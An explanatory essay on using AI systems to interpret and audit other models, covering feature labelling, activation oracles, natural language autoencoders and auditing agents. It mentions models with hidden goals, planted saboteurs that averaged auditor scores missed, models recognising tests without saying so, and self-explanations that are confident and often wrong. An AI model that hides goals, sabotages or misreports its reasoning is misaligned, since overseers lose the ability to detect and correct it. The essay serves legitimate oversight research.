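A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, far too many for people to label, so researchers have language models do it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. For each feature, a program collects passages of text that activate it, and a language model writes a label describing what they have in common. The language model then receives a test set in which some passages activate the feature and others are random. It uses the label to predict which are which, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's score. People can use a high-scoring label to predict when the feature is active, but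 not to learn what the model under study uses it for.

An activation oracle is more flexible. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Someone picks a passage of text, gives the oracle the activations the other model produced while processing it, and asks, for example, whether the other model represents the user as a child.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. If the activation encodes a rhyme that the model being studied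 is planning, a description that omits the rhyme gives the second model less information for rebuilding it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the descriptions are tested this way because they can't be marked directly, since nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

An auditing agent is a language model that is given a goal and a set of tools and carries out the whole investigation, from choosing the questions to forming and testing a hypothesis and writing the report. Anthropic built three such agents in 2025. One investigates a model for hidden goals. Another writes tests, 88% of which measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted.

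### A model in place of the human judge

In SHIFT, a person decided which features a classifier of professions should ignore. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave this job to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. For each feature, they showed Claude the five passages that most activated the feature, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the five words or word fragments the feature most promoted. Claude then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to each concept, such as gender or profession.

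The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the model's instructions after looking at cases where its ratings differed from their labels. Agreement then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree, so the model was a mediocre substitute for a person on individual features. It often gave a 0 to features that were related to a concept. SHIFT deletes the features the model rates as unrelated to profession, so a missed connection can remove a feature the classifier needs. The researchers therefore treated any rating of 1 or more as a connection.

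Even so, deleting features made biased classifiers more accurate in both language models studied. The judge also had little effect on which sparse autoencoders did best. Scores with and without its filter had a correlation of 0.81. A faster method that used gender labels and no judge was a good proxy for the version with one, but that doesn't show that the judge's choices repair a classifier as well as a person's would.

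Someone without such labels can now write one sentence saying that the classifier should predict profession, then let a language model handle the features.

### Disputed readings that still help

Factory inspection provides a test of how correct a reading has to be. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) uses PatchCore, a program that looks for faulty products in photographs. PatchCore stores numerical descriptions of small patches from photographs of good products. It compares each patch of a new photograph with the most similar stored patch and treats a large difference as a sign of a fault. But a reflection can also cause a large difference, and PatchCore can't tell a reflection from a fault.

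For each type of product, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to split these differences into 64 features. They showed GPT-5.6 Sol image patches that activated a feature, along with similar patches that didn't. The model described the feature and labelled it "anomaly", "distractor" or "uncertain". For example, it labelled "localized glossy glare or specular highlight" a distractor and "bent or misaligned header pins" an anomaly. A program then set the distractors to zero, multiplied the anomalies by a factor between 1 and 5, and had PatchCore score the photograph again, so no person had to read the labels.

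In the table below, as in the tests on "quirky" models, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns come from a separate set of three products, photographed first under the usual conditions and then with changes such as different lighting or backgrounds.

| How the program chose which features to suppress and amplify | 40 types of product | 3 further types, usual conditions | 3 further types, changed conditions |
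|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.872 | 0.875 | 0.607 |
| At random | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.606 |
| By how well each feature separated faulty from good products in a small sample | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.564 |
| By the language model's labels | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.660 |

The language model's labels did best in every column. Under changed conditions, choosing features by meaning made the detector better, while choosing them by statistics from the sample made it worse. A feature that represents glare is still irrelevant when the lights move, even if glare happened to coincide with faults in the sample. But most of that improvement came from circuit boards, where the score rose from 0.394, which is worse than guessing, to 0.521, which is about as good as guessing. Nobody could rely on this detector for circuit boards under those conditions.

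The researchers repeated the labelling on ten types of product with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. GPT and Gemma gave the same label to 81.1% of features, GPT and Qwen to 69.5%, and Gemma and Qwen to 67.8%. The lowest figure is less impressive than it looks. In the study as a whole, GPT called about 35% of features anomalies and 64% distractors, and two judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on

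0.35² + 0.64² ≈ 53%

of features. Two conflicting labels can't both be right, so if each feature has one correct label, either Gemma or Qwen got at least 16% wrong. Yet the changes raised the detector's score whichever model supplied the labels, from 0.865 to 0.885 with GPT, 0.890 with Gemma and 0.879 with Qwen.

A reading can therefore be wrong in many details and still be useful, at least under conditions like these. The labels had to be better than random, because random choices lowered the score on the 40 types of product. But the detector tolerated mistakes well. Suppressing random features without amplifying any hardly changed its average score, and most of the difference between anomalies and distractors came from a minority of features with large effects. The researchers also had photographs of real faults, which they used to set the amplification factor and to check whether the changes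 helped. They found that with one of three image-recognition networks, the changes made the detector slightly worse on average.

Safety work sometimes has the same advantages. A developer who corrects sycophancy can measure the result, so an AI reader that mislabels a fifth of the features may still do more good than harm. But someone who reads a summary of a single sabotage alarm has to decide about that one case, with no others to average it with. An error could mean releasing a dangerous model or ignoring a real warning.

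### Asking for the cause of ordinary behaviour

An AI investigator can find readable causes for odd behaviour without looking inside the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated procedure called CHIVE. It samples a model's answers to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly taken from real conversations, and an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how each edit changes how often that behaviour occurs.

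In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining code and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agent concluded that Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. A person can understand this quickly and check whether the next model has the same fault. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

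The researchers then tested whether tools that read activations help predict the result of such an edit. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult labelled sparse-autoencoder features, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't benefit from the tools either. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying different instructions and settings for each tool, but this made no difference.

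The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tool often find planted faults because the fault appears as a concept that is nowhere in the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the conversation itself, so it doesn't stand out in a list of active concepts.

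This result is a serious problem for today's AI readers, but a less serious one for the proposal that an AI system read a full explanation. Activations record what a model represents at one moment, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require access to weights or circuits. A mechanistic explanation would have to contain the missing connections, though an AI reader might still fail to find the right one among billions.

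The test also excluded any tool that could change the prompt or the activations, because using one would have meant running the experiment Claude was supposed to predict. In practice, an investigator can run the experiment. The tools the test allowed would be most valuable when nobody can run it cleanly, such as when checking whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. The result doesn't measure how well the tools work in such cases, but it gives no reason for confidence.

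### What agents do with the evidence

Giving an agent good evidence doesn't ensure that it reaches the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In one part of their benchmark, the agent could read summaries of 50 conversations that Petri had held with the model under investigation. Its success rate was 35.5% without the summaries and 30.9% with them. Agents with summaries questioned the model only about a third as often. In about half of their runs, they pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents without summaries almost never raised.

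The summaries helped with some faults but not others. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, agents identified models that give in to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 runs without them. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 runs without the summaries to 37 with them. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

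Agents also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model complete raw text, they never did. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the researchers expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. For now, a summary can mislead an agent in much the same way as a person, by leading it to investigate only what the summary suggests.

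### What a summary leaves out or makes up

A summary has to omit nearly everything, possibly including what matters. *SAEBench* describes a fault in sparse autoencoders called feature absorption, in which a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and skip an arbitrary 5%, because other features respond to those words instead. A language model would label the feature "words that start with S", and the label would pass most tests. If a feature for attempts to disable monitoring had a similar gap, someone relying on its label would not know that it misses some attempts. Averages can cause a similar problem. An automated auditor's average scores hid two of Anthropic's three saboteurs. A reader can recover an omitted detail by asking about it, but only if they suspect that something is missing.

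A summary may also describe something that isn't there. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, quotes a warning from the paper on natural language autoencoders that the describing model could "describe structure that is not actually present". Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text. Checking a description by reconstructing the activation from it offers limited protection, since the description may contain enough truth to rebuild most of the activation and still include some invention. The essay concludes that such tools don't provide understanding and may not provide safety either. That is a fair worry where nobody can test a description, but it is too pessimistic where people can, because an invented cause that fails its test wastes only the time spent on it.

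Training a model to explain itself doesn't remove the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the explanations from their investigations, then gave each model's new explanations to other models, which used them to predict its behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. An official deciding whether to trust a developer would probably find such explanations persuasive. Before safety work relies on a summary, somebody has to establish that it is true. Lee and colleagues would do this by requiring claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

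Asking questions also brings back the problem of unspecified failures. Someone who only asks an activation oracle about grammar won't learn about a hidden motive. Feature labels and natural language autoencoders partly avoid this, since they describe whatever they find, but somebody still has to choose which activations to examine and which descriptions to take seriously. Their discoveries have been modest so far. In one published example, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt, and one of these tools led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with replies in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four such examples, and Claude Opus could guess the cause of each from a description of the behaviour alone.

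An agent that asks its own questions may do better. Anthropic credits its agent for parallel conversations with finding behaviour later described in the Claude 4 system card, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations tended to drift into. Probably nobody had listed that state in advance as a failure to look for. But the agent worked from conversations, so this doesn't show that an AI system would recognize something equally strange in a mechanism.

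### Understanding on demand

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers what would happen if current safety methods broke down and developers had months or years to find new ones. Human attention would be scarce, and he thinks people might struggle to understand AI systems' solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust and use them. They might also be unable to tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat or is raising a false alarm. His concern is about AI work in general, which includes summaries of mechanisms.

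Summaries would save some of this time. If a short summary cut the review of an alarm from ten minutes to two, a thousand alarms would take 33 hours instead of 167. The saving disappears if the reviewer has to spend the other eight minutes deciding whether to believe the summary. Readers can quickly understand a summary such as "The model relied on the names of the parameters" because they already know the concepts in it, but if a mechanism matches no familiar concept, they have to learn a new one first. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas needed examples and practice, even though they were experts in a game whose rules were well known.

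Defenders of summaries can reply that people only partly understand most of the complex systems they depend on, and get explanations when they need them. The head of an airline doesn't know how a jet engine's control software works. When an engine fails, she asks an engineer, who may ask the manufacturer, and each of them gives a short account of something they know in more detail. She can ground the fleet based on that account. This counts as oversight even though no one in the company could explain the whole aircraft. By that standard, an AI system that answers questions about a model gives the model's developers the same kind of understanding, perhaps faster than a chain of specialists could.

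The airline comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands that one person understand everything, but it is weaker in one respect. If the head of the airline distrusts the first account of a part, she can go to the people who designed it and can open it up. A developer who distrusts a summary of an explanation no human has read can only ask another AI system, which may make the same mistakes if its training was similar, or test what the summary implies, as the agent did when it renamed Gemma's parameters. Testing works only for behaviour that people can safely bring about and observe, which excludes some of the failures they most want explained.
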